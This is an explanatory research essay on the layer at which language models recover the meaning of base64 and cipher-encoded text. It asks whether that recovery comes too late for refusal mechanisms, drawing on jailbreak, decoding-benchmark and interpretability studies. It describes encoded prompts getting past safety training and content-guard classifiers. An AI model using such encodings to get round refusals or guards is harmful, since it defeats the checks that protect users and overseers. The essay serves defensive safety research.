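# At Which Layer Language Models Recover the Meaning of Base64 and Cipher Text, and Whether That Is Too Late for Safety Features

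## Why the layer at which encoded text is understood could matter for safety

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers first train it on a large and varied body of text (pretraining), then train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The pretraining text includes strings in base64 (a standard way of writing computer data in letters and digits) and in simple ciphers, and large models learn to understand some of them. Safety training has often failed to carry over to requests written in these forms. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes this failure to capabilities generalising further than safety training does.

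That account concerns what the training data covered and does not explain what happens inside the network when a model follows an encoded request it would have refused in plain English. One possibility is that the meaning of encoded text forms only in the network's later layers, after the layers that normally detect harm and determine whether to refuse.

### The encodings

The plaintext is the readable text that an encoding or cipher transforms. The payload is the encoded part of a prompt, excluding the instructions and template around it.

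Base64 works on bits. The standard algorithm, which Microsoft's *Base64 Encoding* documents, takes data in groups of 24 bits and maps each group to four characters of 6 bits each. The word "cat" happens to fill one group exactly. Its three letters are the bytes 01100011, 01100001 and 01110100; cut into sixes, the same bits read 011000, 110110, 000101 and 110100, or 24, 54, 5 and 52, and the base64 table gives Y, 2, F and 0 for those numbers. So "cat" becomes Y2F0. (Wei and colleagues describe base64 as turning each byte into three characters; the true ratio is three bytes to four characters.)

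No character in Y2F0 stands for a single letter. The 2, for instance, combines the last two bits of "c" with the first four of "a". A word's encoded form also depends on where the word falls in the sequence of groups. For example, "a cat" becomes YSBjYXQ=, which does not contain Y2F0. The equals sign pads an incomplete final group. *Base-N Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the standard, requires this padding unless a specification says otherwise.

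A Caesar cipher, one of the simplest ciphers, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, wrapping round at the end, so a shift of 3 turns "cat" into "fdw". ROT-13 is a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13. It turns "cat" into "png", and applying it twice restores the original because 13 is half of 26. Only 25 shifts change the text. A general substitution cipher can pair the letters in any one-to-one way, which allows about 4 × 10²⁶ alphabets, one of which might turn "cat" into "qme". A bijection encoding can also replace letters with numbers or other symbols, provided that no two letters share one, so "cat" might become "41 07 88". A newly invented mapping cannot have appeared in a model's pretraining data, so the prompt has to supply it.

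### How a transformer processes text

Almost all current language models are transformers, which take in tokens rather than letters. A preliminary step cuts the text into these tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 100,000 entries. A common word such as "cat" is usually one token, while an encoded string tends to break into short fragments that don't line up with its letters or its bits. The network then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token.

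These vectors pass through the layers in order. Models usually have 12 to 96 or more layers, according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer performs two operations. The first, attention, gathers information across positions by computing, for each token, a weighted sum over only that token and the ones before it, with larger weights for tokens more relevant to the current one. The second, a small feedforward network, processes each position separately.

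With each layer, the vector at a token's position carries more of the token's meaning in context. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At that point, "it" could refer to either the chicken or the road, and its vector may hold something of both.

A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this running total the name residual stream: the vector that the transformer keeps for each token position, which every layer reads and adds to. If h(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, then, leaving out some rescaling,

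h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + f(i, ℓ)

where a is the output of attention, computed from the layer ℓ−1 vectors at positions 1 to i, and f is the output of the feedforward network. Whatever layer 5 adds is therefore still there for layer 20, unless some layer in between removes it. After the last layer an output step turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

When "cat" is written in Base64 as Y2F0, the token vectors entering the first layer contain little or no information about cats. For the model to understand the word, some layer has to add that meaning. The decoding depth is the first layer at which a stated method and threshold can recover the payload's plain meaning from the residual stream.

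### The late-formation hypothesis

Refusing also takes several steps. Some layers produce a harm representation, which is activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless content. A later computation, the refusal decision, uses that representation to determine whether the model declines to answer. The safety depth is the last layer at which supplying a harm representation still changes whether the model refuses. The late-formation hypothesis is that safety behaviour fails on encoded text because decoding depth exceeds safety depth.

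The order of the two depths can matter because, within one forward pass (a single run of the network), a late layer in a standard transformer cannot send its results back to an early one. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) formally describes attention as carrying information from position i at layer ℓ to the same or a later position at layer ℓ+1.

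If the meaning of a payload first appears at layer 25 and position 40 in a 32-layer model, layer 26 can use it at position 40 and at every later position. Layer 15 has already run at position 40 by then, and it can't use the meaning at later positions either, even at position 500, when the model is well into its reply. At each position, layer 15 takes in only what layer 14 produced at that position and earlier ones, and none of that depends on layer 25. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) expresses the same constraint as a count, with information traveling at most L steps in a forward pass through L layers.

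Information from a model's later layers can reach its earlier layers only through the tokens it writes, each of which enters the next pass at the first layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base part of their case for monitoring models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, on this restriction. Tirosh and colleagues note that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, but many tokens together can carry a whole decoded sentence. If a model writes out the decoded sentence in its reasoning, its early layers can then process it like any other plaintext. The hypothesis therefore applies to a model that acts on the payload without writing it out. Even then, a reply in ordinary words gives the early layers some of the content as it grows, though by that point the model has already begun to answer.

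Some newer designs send information from later layers back to earlier ones. Tirosh and colleagues built one that feeds a summary of the model's output back in alongside each new token, and *Turbo Connection* (2026) describes another that passes vectors from several upper layers down to several lower ones. The argument from depth is much weaker for these models.

Ordinary transformers sometimes work out an intermediate result too late to use it, even on harmless tasks. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions that need two facts in sequence, such as who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The model has to identify John Lennon before it can look up Yoko Ono. They collected cases in which a model answered each half correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong. They then copied the vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the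 same position and continued the forward pass. In up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. In these cases, the model had the knowledge it needed, but had worked out the intermediate result only after the layers that could use it.

The 66% is an upper bound, because it counts a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked. The timing evidence is also less consistent than the headline result suggests. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed, but in two of the six models it became readable slightly earlier when the model failed. Models could fail in the same way on encoded text, and the same method could test for this.

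The architecture guarantees the one-way flow, but it doesn't guarantee that the network's safety computation finishes in the early or middle layers. The hypothesis has to assume that separately. If meaning appears at layer 25 of 32, the hypothesis also requires the remaining seven layers to be enough for a useful answer but not enough for a refusal, which is a somewhat delicate balance.

### Four explanations of the same failure

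Wei and colleagues call their explanation mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses a larger and more diverse dataset than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that safety training never covered, and its response to a prompt that uses one of them can lack any safety considerations. They thought it likely that large models learn base64 in pretraining and that safety training contains no inputs so unnatural. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) uses a comparison with computer security to make a similar point, that developers add safety after the fact to a system that can already act on far more inputs than the added training can cover.

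Late formation could cause such a mismatch, but so could at least three other mechanisms, and they may all look alike from outside the model.

1. The model never decodes the payload. No layer carries the plain meaning, and there is nothing for a safety mechanism to act on.
2. The model decodes the payload too late. The meaning forms, but above the safety depth. This is the late-formation hypothesis.
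3. The model decodes the payload in time, but no harm representation forms. The content is there, and the activity that would mark it as harmful in plaintext is missing or too weak.
4. A harm representation forms in time, and no refusal follows.

When a chat model gives an informative, on-topic answer to a harmful encoded prompt, the answer shows that the model recovered the content at some stage, so a failure to decode is a poor explanation for why it didn't refuse. It is a much better explanation when a content guard, a separate classifier that screens prompts for another model, misses the prompt, because the guard may be unable to read text that the other model reads easily.

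Work on unencoded text gives some support to the idea that a model can detect harm without refusing. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that skip layers to save computation. They could detect harmful intent in the intermediate layers, but running or skipping a single later layer could still change whether the reply was safe. One of the systems they tested skips only within layers 17 to 32, the upper half of the network, and its harmful response rate on one benchmark was 41.67%, compared with 8.33% for the full model. Skipping layers affects much more than refusal, so this figure does not establish the safety depth. It is some evidence against late formation, because if layers near the top still influence refusal, content that forms late may still affect it.

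The right fix depends on why the safeguard fails, though researchers do not quite agree on which fix suits which failure. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, a study of two content guards, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that further training on verdicts can help a guard that represented the content and let it through, but cannot help one that never represented it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) recommends more or better safety data if the harm representation has degraded, and repairing the step that uses the representation if it is intact. If the representation forms late, the fix would be different, either a safety computation that extends into higher layers or a step that decodes the payload into plaintext before the model acts on it.

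Refusal rates cannot settle which of the four explanations is right, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* acknowledges, because the model fails to refuse under all of them. Looking inside the network helps only if the method can tell the explanations apart. Zhang and colleagues separated harmful from harmless content with a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a layer's activations carry certain information, and they used the reading from whichever layer gave the best result. A positive reading followed by a "safe" verdict fits harm without refusal, but it fits late formation equally well, since the best layer could lie above the safety depth. A negative reading is even harder to interpret. On genuine ciphers the probe gave no reliable signal, and they recorded those cases as unmeasured, meaning that the method could not tell whether the guard had decoded the content.

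To separate the four explanations, researchers need to make several measurements on the same model. They first choose an encoding that the model can demonstrably decode, then find the layer at which the plain meaning appears and rule out signals that only resemble decoding. They then locate the layers on which refusal depends and compare their depth with that of the layer where the meaning appears.

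## Choosing an encoding and checking that the model can decode it

Two encodings that look equally scrambled to a person can require very different computation from a network. If decoding a cipher takes several steps that each depend on the previous one, the plain meaning cannot appear until several layers have run. But a model may have memorised parts of a common encoding, which would let it skip most of the steps.

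### What the layers have to compute

Decoding base64 means looking up each character's number in the base64 table and undoing the regrouping of bits. Each plaintext letter depends on two neighbouring characters. If the four characters in a group have the values v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄, the three bytes are

b₁ = 4v₁ + ⌊v₂ / 16⌋

b₂ = 16(v₂ mod 16) + ⌊v₃ / 4⌋

b₃ = 64(v₃ mod 4) + v₄

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod" gives the remainder after division. Y2F0 has the values 24, 54, 5 and 52, so its bytes are 99, 97 and 116, the standard codes for "c", "a" and "t".

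The sum is different for each of the three bytes, so a model that decodes this way has to track each character's position in its group of four. The encoding of a word also depends on which of the three bytes it starts at. On its own, "cat" is Y2F0, but " cat" with a leading space is IGNhdA== and "a cat" is YSBjYXQ=. When "cat" starts at the second byte, its encoding always contains Nhd, and the characters on either side depend partly on the neighbouring bytes. When it starts at the third byte, the part that stays the same is jYX. A model that had memorised only Y2F0 would miss the word about two times in three.

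A Caesar cipher with a known shift is much simpler. With the letters numbered from 0 to 25, a shift of k turns ciphertext letter c back into plaintext letter p by

p = (c − k) mod 26

so "fdw", with the numbers 5, 3 and 22 and a shift of 3, gives 2, 0 and 19, or "cat". The neighbouring letters make no difference. A single layer could in principle do this at every position at once, and it wouldn't need arithmetic, since a table of 26 pairs does the same job. If the prompt doesn't give the shift, the model also has to work out which of the 25 possible shifts produces English.

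An unknown substitution cipher is harder because the model has to infer the key from the statistics of the text. The ciphertext "qme" on its own could be "cat", "dog" or any other word with three different letters. Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, trained a small transformer to solve only these ciphers. On texts of fewer than about 30 characters, it often made five or more errors, which fits the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1949 finding that ciphertexts that short have no unique solution. By about 75 characters, more than 90% of its solutions contained at most one error. Its early layers gave more weight to letter frequencies and its later layers formed words, so working out the key took up some of the network's depth.

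With a bijection encoding, the prompt supplies the key, and the model has to look up each letter in it. Suppose the prompt lists c = 41, a = 07 and t = 88, and the payload is "41 07 88". In the simplest scheme, one attention layer attaches each letter to the number beside it in the list. A later layer then matches each number in the payload to its entry in the list and copies the letter to that position in the payload. The model therefore needs two sequential steps to recover the letters.

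Transformers can learn to do something like this. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts that alternate cipher letters with their plaintext. The model could apply keys it had not seen in training, and it could not have memorised all of the about 2⁸⁸ possible keys. It often correctly decoded even cipher letters missing from the examples, apparently because it had also learned how common each English letter is. Because this model was trained on the task itself, the result shows what the architecture can do, but not whether a general chat model does it.

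Even after recovering every letter, the model still has to combine "c", "a" and "t" into something that means cat. It doesn't have to do this in ordinary text, where the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) makes "cat" a single token.

### Tokens and memorised strings

The tokeniser makes encoded text harder to read letter by letter. It might split Y2F0, the Base64 form of "cat", into Y2 and F0, so that the first token holds all of "c" and half of "a". If it instead splits the text into Y, 2F and 0, the middle token holds all of "a" and two bits of each neighbouring letter. The ROT-13 form of "understand", "haqrefgnaq", might be split into "haq", "ref", "gn" and "aq".

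To shift "haq" letter by letter, the model needs to know which letters it contains. According to *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), the vector a model looks up for a token does not fully encode the token's letters, particularly those after the first, and models rebuild the spelling in their middle and higher layers. That work covered ordinary tokens. If the same holds for fragments of ciphertext, a model that decodes letter by letter uses some of its layers to recover the spelling before it can start decoding.

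Encoded text also tends to take more tokens, so one English word may be spread over several positions, and the model has to use attention to combine the pieces. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025), Fang and Marks had to truncate their training texts at 2,048 tokens because converting English to ROT-13 made them longer.

A model can avoid much of this work by memorizing whole fragments, much as it memorizes foreign words. The blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* suggests that models learn base64 because websites contain so much of it, and understanding it helps a model predict those pages. A model could then store the meaning of a frequent fragment such as Y2F0 and recall it without regrouping any bits.

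Random strings can help tell memory from calculation, since a model can't have memorised them. *Base64Bench*, a benchmark from October 2025, includes both common words and random characters. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, decoded some of the common words but failed on the more random strings, which suggests it mostly relied on memory. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model, perfectly decoded 58% of strings of about 130 random characters, so it must have been computing at least part of the answer.

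This makes it hard to give a single decoding depth for base64. A memorised word might become readable after one lookup, while a rare name in the same sentence might need several layers of bit regrouping. Researchers can check for this by placing the same word at all three offsets and by comparing common words with rare ones. A newly invented bijection removes the problem of memorised fragments, but the model then has to do the lookup as well, which might add depth.

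### Testing whether the model can decode

If the model never recovers the payload's meaning, it has no decoding depth, and any depth a method reports is meaningless. Methods still report depths in such cases because harmful and harmless payloads can differ in length and other surface features that survive encoding. Zhang and colleagues found that, on one content guard, probe readings passed a conventional significance test for at least ten encodings that the guard's base model could not decode.

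They measured decoding ability separately, by having a model write out the plaintext. The guards themselves could only return verdicts, so Zhang and colleagues tested the chat models that they took as the guards' bases, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They showed each model an encoded payload, asked for the decoded text and nothing else, and allowed up to 256 tokens. A response counted as a recovery if it met any of these conditions:

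- It matched the plaintext exactly.
- It contained the plaintext.
- It reached a character similarity of at least 0.75 and also matched at least 0.6 of the plaintext's content words.
- It matched at least 0.8 of the content words in any order, a rule they needed for payloads with the words reversed.

The content-word requirement rejects responses that reproduce the plaintext's opening but miss its payload. Suppose the plaintext is "Please explain how to bake bread" and the model writes "Please explain how to tie knots". By one common measure, the two strings have a character similarity of about 0.76, high enough to pass on similarity alone. But the response fails because it matches only one of the three content words ("explain", "bake" and "bread"). Zhang and colleagues found that a shared opening could push the similarity as high as 0.9 even when the payload was absent. They had started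 with exact matching but dropped it because it marked genuine decodes as failures.

Llama-3.1-8B recovered nothing on 12 of the 19 encodings tested, and Mistral-7B recovered nothing on 14. The set included twelve ciphers and character codes, such as base64, ROT-13 and Morse code. Another two encodings reordered the text, and five disguised its surface, for example by putting invisible characters between the letters. Llama's complete failures included at least one Caesar shift. A surface disguise leaves much of the plaintext in place, so decoding one is little evidence about whether meaning forms in late layers. Models this small may not decode real ciphers well enough for a study to measure where meaning forms.

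Passing the test is still not quite enough, because a model might decode on request and otherwise leave the payload unread. Zhang and colleagues asked the chat models to decode, but the prompts they used to probe the guards only named the encoding. Ability can also vary between payloads, so it seems safest to test each one, in a prompt close to the one used for the depth measurement, and to take depth readings only where the model succeeds. The failures can serve as a control, since a method that also gives a "decoding depth" for them is measuring something other than decoding.

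Similarity scores need their own baseline. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) included text encrypted with AES, a modern standard that no model can break by reading the ciphertext. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts still had an average character similarity of 0.21 to the true plaintext. A score of 0.2 on another cipher is therefore not evidence of partial understanding.

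### Which models decode what

Among 2024 models on the same benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly recovered 98% of texts in a Caesar cipher with a shift of 3, and OpenAI's GPT-4o recovered 66%. On Atbash, which swaps "a" with "z", "b" with "y" and so on, Claude recovered 92% and GPT-4o only 12%. Both ciphers replace each letter with one fixed letter, so GPT-4o's lower score on Atbash probably has more to do with familiarity than with the amount of computation. Maskey and colleagues concluded that models could decode only the schemes that occur in their pretraining text. That fairly described most of the models they tested, but it may not hold for later ones.

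Small open models are still weak at ciphers. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Gross, Kaya and colleagues asked three of them and GPT-5 to write common English words in ten ciphers. They told the models not to think first and included two or three worked examples in each prompt. The table gives the number of exact answers out of 30 for five of the ciphers.

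| Cipher | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 30 |
| ROT-13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Caesar, shift 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Atbash | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Leetspeak ("w4t3r" for "water") | 12 | 24 | 13 | 30 |

The three small models are nearly the same size, yet Gemma did far better on base64 and Qwen on the Caesar cipher, so parameter count alone doesn't show which encodings a model can handle. The zeros also overstate the failure somewhat, because Llama and Gemma were often wrong by only one or two characters. The models also had to write in a cipher rather than read one. Most models on *Base64Bench* decoded better than they encoded, so a zero for writing does not rule out some ability to read.

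The same caution applies to a failure that Fang and Marks report. They prompted the open models Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models of about 30 billion parameters to reason in ROT-13. None produced legible ROT-13, even when the prompt included the letter table and the question was as simple as the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku could do it, but its weights are not public, so they fine-tuned an open model. Reasoning in a cipher requires a model to write it fluently as well as read it, so the models that failed may have been able to read ROT-13 better than they could write it.

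*Base64Bench* is the best available evidence on decoding without reasoning. It covers 34 kinds of text, from ordinary words to imitation passwords, and the models had to output only the encoded or decoded string, without using tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the tasks exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting, got 65.8%. When a similarity of 0.95 or more counted as correct, both Claude models scored about 90%. Models with around 8 billion parameters could barely do the tasks, and those with around 17 billion began to have some success.

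Reading a model's layers requires access to its weights, but the models with the best published decoding scores are closed, and many of the open models that take little compute to study can't decode encoded text. A larger open model is a reasonable compromise, provided researchers first test that it can decode the encoding they chose.

Even much stronger models can fail to decipher text when they don't know the key. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) disguised text in five languages, including French and Hindi, with substitution ciphers that mapped vowels to vowels and consonants to consonants. They asked GPT-5.1 to guess the language, work out the cipher, decipher the text and translate it into English. For four of the five languages, its usual guess was English. Even when it guessed the language correctly, its deciphered text was barely closer to the original than chance. English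 text might well be easier, and Bafna and colleagues allow that a model with special training or more ciphertext could succeed. Still, an unknown substitution cipher is a poor choice for measuring depth unless the model has passed an ability test on the same kind of text.

There seems to be no systematic test of how well the frontier models of 2026 decode without writing out steps. In an informal test from April, *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) gave several chatbots one harmless ROT-13 sentence asking them to call the writer Christopher. OpenAI's Instant 5.2, DeepSeek's instant model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro all did so. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 gave no answer because a safety filter paused the chat. *Base64Bench* left out three Claude models that refused the task or triggered filters too often, so the lack of a score for these models isn't evidence that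 they can't decode.

### Why written steps do not settle the question

All three successful models produced some reasoning before they replied, though Sweigart took the result as evidence that even "instant" models understand a Caesar cipher. DeepSeek's reasoning, which is visible in full, runs for 21 seconds and converts the sentence letter by letter (P to C, N to A, A to N). Because each converted letter is fed back in as a token, a model can decode text of almost any length this way while doing very little in each forward pass. Success therefore doesn't show whether a model could recover the meaning in a single pass.

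Turning off reasoning removes only part of the problem, and for some models it isn't entirely possible. *Base64Bench* notes that GPT-5's API has no way to turn reasoning off completely. Gross and colleagues used an instruction not to think, which is a weaker control than a setting. Writing out the answer can also help the model decode, because each pass has to produce only the next token and can read the words already decoded as ordinary English. After "The cat sat on the", the model can guess the next word with little help from the ciphertext.

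A stricter test would ask a question whose answer fits in a single token. For example, a researcher could encode "The cat slept on the roof", ask which animal it mentions, and accept only the first token of the reply. If the model gets this right across many sentences with different animals, it must have recovered that word without writing out the plaintext. Tests on other tasks already use this kind of question. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died, without written steps, in 128 attempts out of 128. Some recent models can evidently combine facts within a forward pass, but this result doesn't show whether they can also decode a cipher within one.

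A model that passes the decoding check only when it writes out the plaintext is poorly suited to measuring the layer at which meaning is recovered, because it may not represent the meaning of the whole payload in any layer before it starts to reply.

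## Choosing a method for reading the layers

Once a model has shown that it can decode a payload without writing it out, researchers can look for the layer where the plain meaning appears. The layer they find depends partly on the method they use. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), switching from one common method to a close variant made the same computation visible six layers earlier.

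Lenses convert a layer's vector into a readable ranking of vocabulary tokens. Probes and similarity scores instead compare the vector with a reference computed from plaintext and return a number.

### The logit lens

A transformer's output step normalises the final vector, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token scores higher the more closely the vector matches its row. The logit lens applies the same step to the vector from an earlier layer:

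scores(i, ℓ) = W_U norm(h(i, ℓ))

The final vector is h(i, ℓ) plus everything the later layers add, so using the logit lens is equivalent to setting those additions to zero (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*).

To measure the decoding depth of an encoded sentence such as "The cat slept on the roof", a researcher could record the first layer at which "cat" ranks among the top 20 tokens. The measured depth depends heavily on this cut-off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 12-layer model in which the right token enters the top 20 at layer 6 but ranks first only at the last layer. Its relative depth is 0.5 with a top-20 cut-off and 1.0 if the token must rank first.

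The logit lens assumes that earlier layers store information in the form the output step expects. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and W_U gave "cat" the row (1, 0) and "dog" the row (0, 1). If a middle layer stored cats as (0, 1), the logit lens would return "dog" even though the layer had encoded a cat. Mismatches in real models are messier and often produce noise.

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. With cipher text, the same fault would fill the readings with ciphertext fragments, regardless of how much the model had decoded. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose which script to write in, limits its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers because earlier readings can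 be unreliable. That precaution is reasonable, but a study of encoded text that did the same could not detect decoding in earlier layers.

The logit lens can also miss decoded text because it shows predictions of the next token. While a model reads a payload, the next token is usually another ciphertext fragment, which may outrank the plaintext word "cat" at every layer even if the vector carries the word's meaning. If the plaintext never appears in the logit lens, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't decode it.

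### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to correct the mismatch between layers. It adds a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer:

scores(i, ℓ) = W_U norm(A_ℓ h(i, ℓ) + b_ℓ)

In the two-number example, training would make A swap the numbers, turning (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the lens would output "cat". To train the lens, researchers run the model on ordinary text and adjust A and b to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the lens's probabilities are from the model's final ones. The target is the model's own output rather than human labels, so training does not push the lens to add information the model lacks.

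A learned lens can decode the middle layers much more accurately than the logit lens. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, decoding accuracy in those layers was about 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned lens. But learned lenses don't always help. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), the tuned lens made the correct outputs slightly harder to read on most of six models.

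Training the tuned lens to match the final output is also a drawback when researchers want to read an intermediate step. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. Suppose a payload encodes "Name the capital of France". The model has to recover "France" before it can answer "Paris", but the tuned lens may show "Paris" and never "France". A researcher who counts only "France" would then miss the decoding, and counting "Paris" instead would measure the answer.

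Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens partly to avoid this. It replaces the learned map with an average of derivatives:

scores(i, ℓ) = W_U norm(J_ℓ h(i, ℓ))

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(i′, L) / ∂h(i, ℓ)

where L is the final layer and the average runs over many prompts, all positions i, and all positions i′ from i onwards. J_ℓ estimates how a small change to the vector at layer ℓ would change the final vector at the same position and later ones. The words that rank highest are therefore those that the vector makes the model more likely to produce at some point, which may not be the next token.

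In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the top token was "orange" across a range of layers. In the final layers it was "edly", the fragment the model was about to write. Similarly, the meaning of a decoded payload might be readable in the middle layers but hidden in the final ones by the next ciphertext fragment.

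The Jacobian lens can also miss early decoding, because its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Barez and colleagues put its most informative range at about 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If "cat" first appeared in the readings at 38%, the model might have decoded the word well before that point.

All three lenses rank single tokens, so longer words come out in pieces. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a question that involved the unstated concept of photosynthesis, and the Jacobian lens's closest result was the fragment "phot". The readings are easier to interpret if the payload's main words are single tokens in plaintext, like "cat".

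### Fitting a lens on ordinary text

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both depend on the text they are fitted on. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses on English and on Chinese text and applied them to the same vectors from 80 prompts. On Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses ranked different tokens first for 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on separate samples of the same language ranked different tokens first for only 1% to 10% of prompts.

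For one Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦, the Chinese name for London, from the same Qwen3.5-9B vector. On that model, He and colleagues also tried a simpler relative of the tuned lens, whose English and Chinese versions disagreed for 24% to 94% of prompts.

Some of this disagreement was more about wording than content. He et al. broke each lens's top score into components and looked for the largest. When the two Jacobian lenses gave different tokens, the largest component was the same in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. A researcher who searches a lens's output for plaintext words should therefore probably accept translations and close synonyms.

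Ciphertext could cause worse trouble, because ordinary text contains so little of it. A tuned lens's A and b are only reliable for vectors like those in the fitting data, and a ciphertext position may produce very different ones. The lens might turn these into noise and miss the content, or it might map them onto common English words and show plaintext that the model hasn't recovered. No published study seems to have applied a tuned lens to encoded input. *How Alignment Routes* (2026), for example, uses the logit lens and probes on cipher text.

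Refitting the lens on ciphertext alone would not solve this, because at most positions the model's best prediction is the next ciphertext fragment. A lens trained to match that prediction would learn to show "fdw", the Caesar form of "cat", instead of "cat".

It would be more cautious to fit one lens on ordinary text and another on a mixture of plain and encoded text, and to accept a decoding depth only when the two roughly agree. The logit lens is a useful further check because it isn't fitted to any text, so if "cat" appears in its output too, the word can't be an artifact of fitting.

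### Concept probes and transferred probes

A concept probe compares a vector with a direction taken from plaintext. The simplest direction is a difference between two averages:

v(ℓ) = mean of h(ℓ) for texts about cats − mean of h(ℓ) for texts about other things

Gurnee and colleagues built directions in much this way. They recorded the vector just before the model replied to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, then subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. To test an encoded sentence, a researcher computes the cosine between its vector h and the direction v:

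score = (v · h) / (|v| |h|)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The decoding depth is the first layer at which encoded sentences about cats reliably score higher than other encoded sentences. The concept doesn't have to be a single token, so photosynthesis would be as easy to test as cats. But the direction may also pick up whatever else the cat texts had in common, such as pets or homes, and a high score may mean only that the model has recovered the general topic.

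A transferred probe is a classifier that researchers fit on labelled plaintext and apply to encoded text without refitting. A common form is

p = σ(w(ℓ) · h + b(ℓ))

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here w and b are a probe's weights and offset, fitted separately for each layer.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two encoded sentences about cats score 0.9 and 0.4, and two about other things score 0.5 and 0.1. The cat sentence scores higher in three of the four cat/non-cat pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If encoding lowered every sentence's w · h by 3, a fixed cut-off might label them all negative, but the AUROC wouldn't change.

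A probe fitted directly on encoded text could succeed before the model had decoded anything. In a Caesar cipher with a shift of 3, "cat" is always "fdw", so the probe could separate the cat sentences at the first layer by detecting "fdw". In base64 it would have to learn only three strings, one for each offset. A probe fitted on plaintext was not fitted on any of these strings, so it has to rely on something that the encoded and plain sentences share.

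Because this test is strict, a low AUROC is ambiguous. The model may not have decoded the text, or it may represent the decoded content in a somewhat different direction from the one it uses for plaintext. Unless another method distinguishes these cases, it remains unknown whether the model has decoded the text at that layer.

### Centred cosine similarity

Researchers can also compare each encoded sentence directly with its plaintext twin, which requires no labels and no chosen concept. If x is the encoded sentence's vector at some layer and y is the plaintext's, the centred cosine similarity is

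c = cos(x − m_x, y − m_y)

where m_x is the average vector over all the encoded sentences at that layer and m_y is the average over all the plaintexts.

Without subtracting the average vector, almost any two sentences can look alike. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first number. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Subtracting separate averages for encoded and plain text also removes any constant difference between the two formats.

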